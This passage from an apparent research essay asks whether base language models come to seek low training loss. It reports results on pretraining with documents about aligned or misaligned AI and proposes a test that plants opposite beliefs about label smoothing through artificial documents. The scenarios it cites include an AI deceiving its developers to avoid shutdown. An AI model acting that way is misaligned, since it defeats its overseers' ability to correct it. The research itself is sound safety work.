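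The researchers then presented scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers to avoid shutdown. They had written the artificial documents to match the set of questions based on articles, but not the set based on textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Questions matched by the documents | Other questions |
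|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect even on questions they didn't match, while the effect of documents about misaligned AI didn't extend to unmatched questions. Some of the benefit of the documents about well-behaved AI survived later training. After all four models had the same further training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time on the matched questions, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary data.

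This is what we would expect from a data-modeller. Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave. A model trained on many stories about well-behaved assistants will predict good behaviour, even if it has no preference of its own. For the same reason, if pretraining documents often described language models as craving low loss, a data-modeller would write about such cravings when it wrote as a language model.

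### Whether base models know what they are

It is unclear whether a base model has any situational awareness. In a forum discussion about whether models might notice artificial documents in their training data, one participant doubted that pretraining would produce situational awareness by default, even in models much more capable than current ones. Another agreed, arguing that a base model has no single personality until later training gives it one. On this view, only the assistant that emerges from later training could use what the base model learned about its own training.

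Base models sometimes write as if they knew they were language models. One proposed explanation is that models can recognize mistakes more easily than they can avoid them. When a model continues its own text, it may detect that the text doesn't read like a human's and treat it as written by a language model. Because language models often write about being language models, the continuation then does too.

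*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* shows that a base model can also sustain such a role. The experiment left the parameters of Qwen3-4B-Base unchanged and trained only a set of adjustments to its internal activity. With these adjustments, the model consistently called itself an AI assistant.

A data-modeller could do all of this, since recognizing that an AI wrote a text helps predict what comes next. Loss-seeking also requires the belief that a training program is scoring the model's current output. During pretraining, the model's input is usually text that a person wrote, so recognizing its own style would rarely lead the model to that belief.

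### A proposed test

The following test is a new proposal, not a published experiment. It adapts the method of giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader, but uses a base model and beliefs about how the training program computes the loss. The two copies would receive documents that make opposite claims about where the program applies label smoothing, which treats the correct token as slightly uncertain.

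With a smoothing level of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the report that gives the lowest expected loss is

best report = 0.9 × p + 0.1/100,000

where p is the token's true probability. If "Paris" has a true probability of 0.99, the best report is 0.891. A nonsensical token with a true probability of almost zero should get about 0.000001.

In the simplest version of the test, one copy would be finetuned on text stating that the program always uses smoothing, and the other on text stating that it never does. Both copies would still be trained with the ordinary loss. If the first copy began to spread its probabilities as smoothing requires, this loss would rise by up to about 0.1 nats per token, and gradient descent would start to remove the behaviour that the test is meant to detect.

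To avoid this, the documents could claim that smoothing applies only to passages with a certain heading. One copy's documents would state that the program smooths the loss on passages headed "Archive K" and uses the ordinary loss on passages headed "Archive M". The other copy's documents would swap the two headings. No finetuning document would itself have either heading, so no training step could directly correct a response to it.

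The researchers would then give both copies the same unrelated passages under each heading and measure:

gap = (average probability of the likeliest token where the copy expects the ordinary loss) − (the same average where it expects smoothing)

Each heading is paired with smoothing in one copy and with the ordinary loss in the other, so any effect of the heading's wording should roughly cancel. A loss-seeker that believed the documents and applied them to itself would have a gap of about 0.099 on tokens with a true probability of 0.99. A data-modeller would have a gap of zero, because the claims are about the scoring, not the text.

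Either result is compatible with Turner's claim that training need not produce a desire for the score, but a clear gap would refute the stronger claim that training cannot produce one. Those who expect capable models to converge on seeking low loss should predict a gap that grows as base models learn more about their situation. The view that training leaves motives open gives no firm prediction, since the result could vary between models with similar losses, though the atrophy argument gives some reason to expect a small gap.

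### The main confound and some controls

The documents might change what a model expects the text to contain. For example, a data-modeller might infer that developers smooth the loss on Archive K because the archive is full of errors. It would then become less confident for reasons unrelated to its score.

The documents should therefore say that both archives contain the same kind of text. Researchers should also check what the copies believe by having them complete sentences about each archive. They could also look at where the lost probability goes. If a model expects the passages to be harder to predict, most of it should go to plausible alternatives such as "Lyon". Smoothing requires the model to spread it equally over all tokens, including nonsensical ones. But a model that expected random errors would also do this.

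A test with another pair of copies could use this overlap. Their documents would claim that copying errors had replaced one token in ten with a random token in one archive but not in the other. The best prediction for a token in the damaged archive follows the same formula as smoothing, so any competent model that believed this claim should change its predictions. The table shows the probability that each kind of model would give "Paris" if the true probability of "Paris" in undamaged text were 0.99.

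| Model | Claim that the loss is smoothed | Claim that one token in ten is random |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-seeker | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Data-modeller | 0.99 | 0.891 |
| Any model that doesn't connect the scoring claim with itself | 0.99 | 0.891 |
| Any model that didn't absorb the documents | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This comparison would work only near the start of a passage. A passage with one random token in ten would have a 12 percent chance of containing no errors in its first 20 tokens, and a 0.5 percent chance in its first 50. A good predictor that had seen no errors would therefore soon assign a high probability to the passage being undamaged.

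Researchers could also test a claim that should make a loss-seeking model more confident, such as that the loss is one minus the probability of the correct token. To minimise its expected loss under this rule, a model should put all its probability on the most likely token. If claims about smoothing made a model less confident and claims about this rule made it more confident, beliefs about the text would be a harder way to explain both changes. The claims about smoothing would have to suggest careless writing, while the claims about this rule would have to suggest unusually predictable writing.

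Some evidence suggests that finetuning can install beliefs that affect unrelated tasks. In most experiments in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained to believe they were worthless expressed their own needs 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less often than models trained to believe they were worthy. As a control, the study measured accuracy on factual questions. In two of the models, opposite beliefs changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points, but in Qwen3-8B, negative beliefs lowered it by 1.5 to 5.5 points. The proposed test would need a similar control, because a copy that had become worse at predicting text in general might also become less confident.

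"Belief" may not be the right word for what such training changes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it could predict the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions were good for highly capable models and generally worse for weaker ones. A small base model might therefore learn to repeat the claims about scoring without being able to use them.

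A gap of zero could mean that the model does not care about its loss, does not know that the documents are about it, or cannot work out the best response to the new rule. To check whether the test can detect a loss-seeker, researchers could deliberately train one. They would describe a scoring rule at the top of each passage, varying the rule across passages, and train the model using the rule described. They would then see whether it also adapts to a new rule that it has read about only in documents. If the test detects this model but finds no gap in ordinary base models, and those base models can explain how the new rule applies to their own training, that would be fairly good evidence that they are not loss-seekers.
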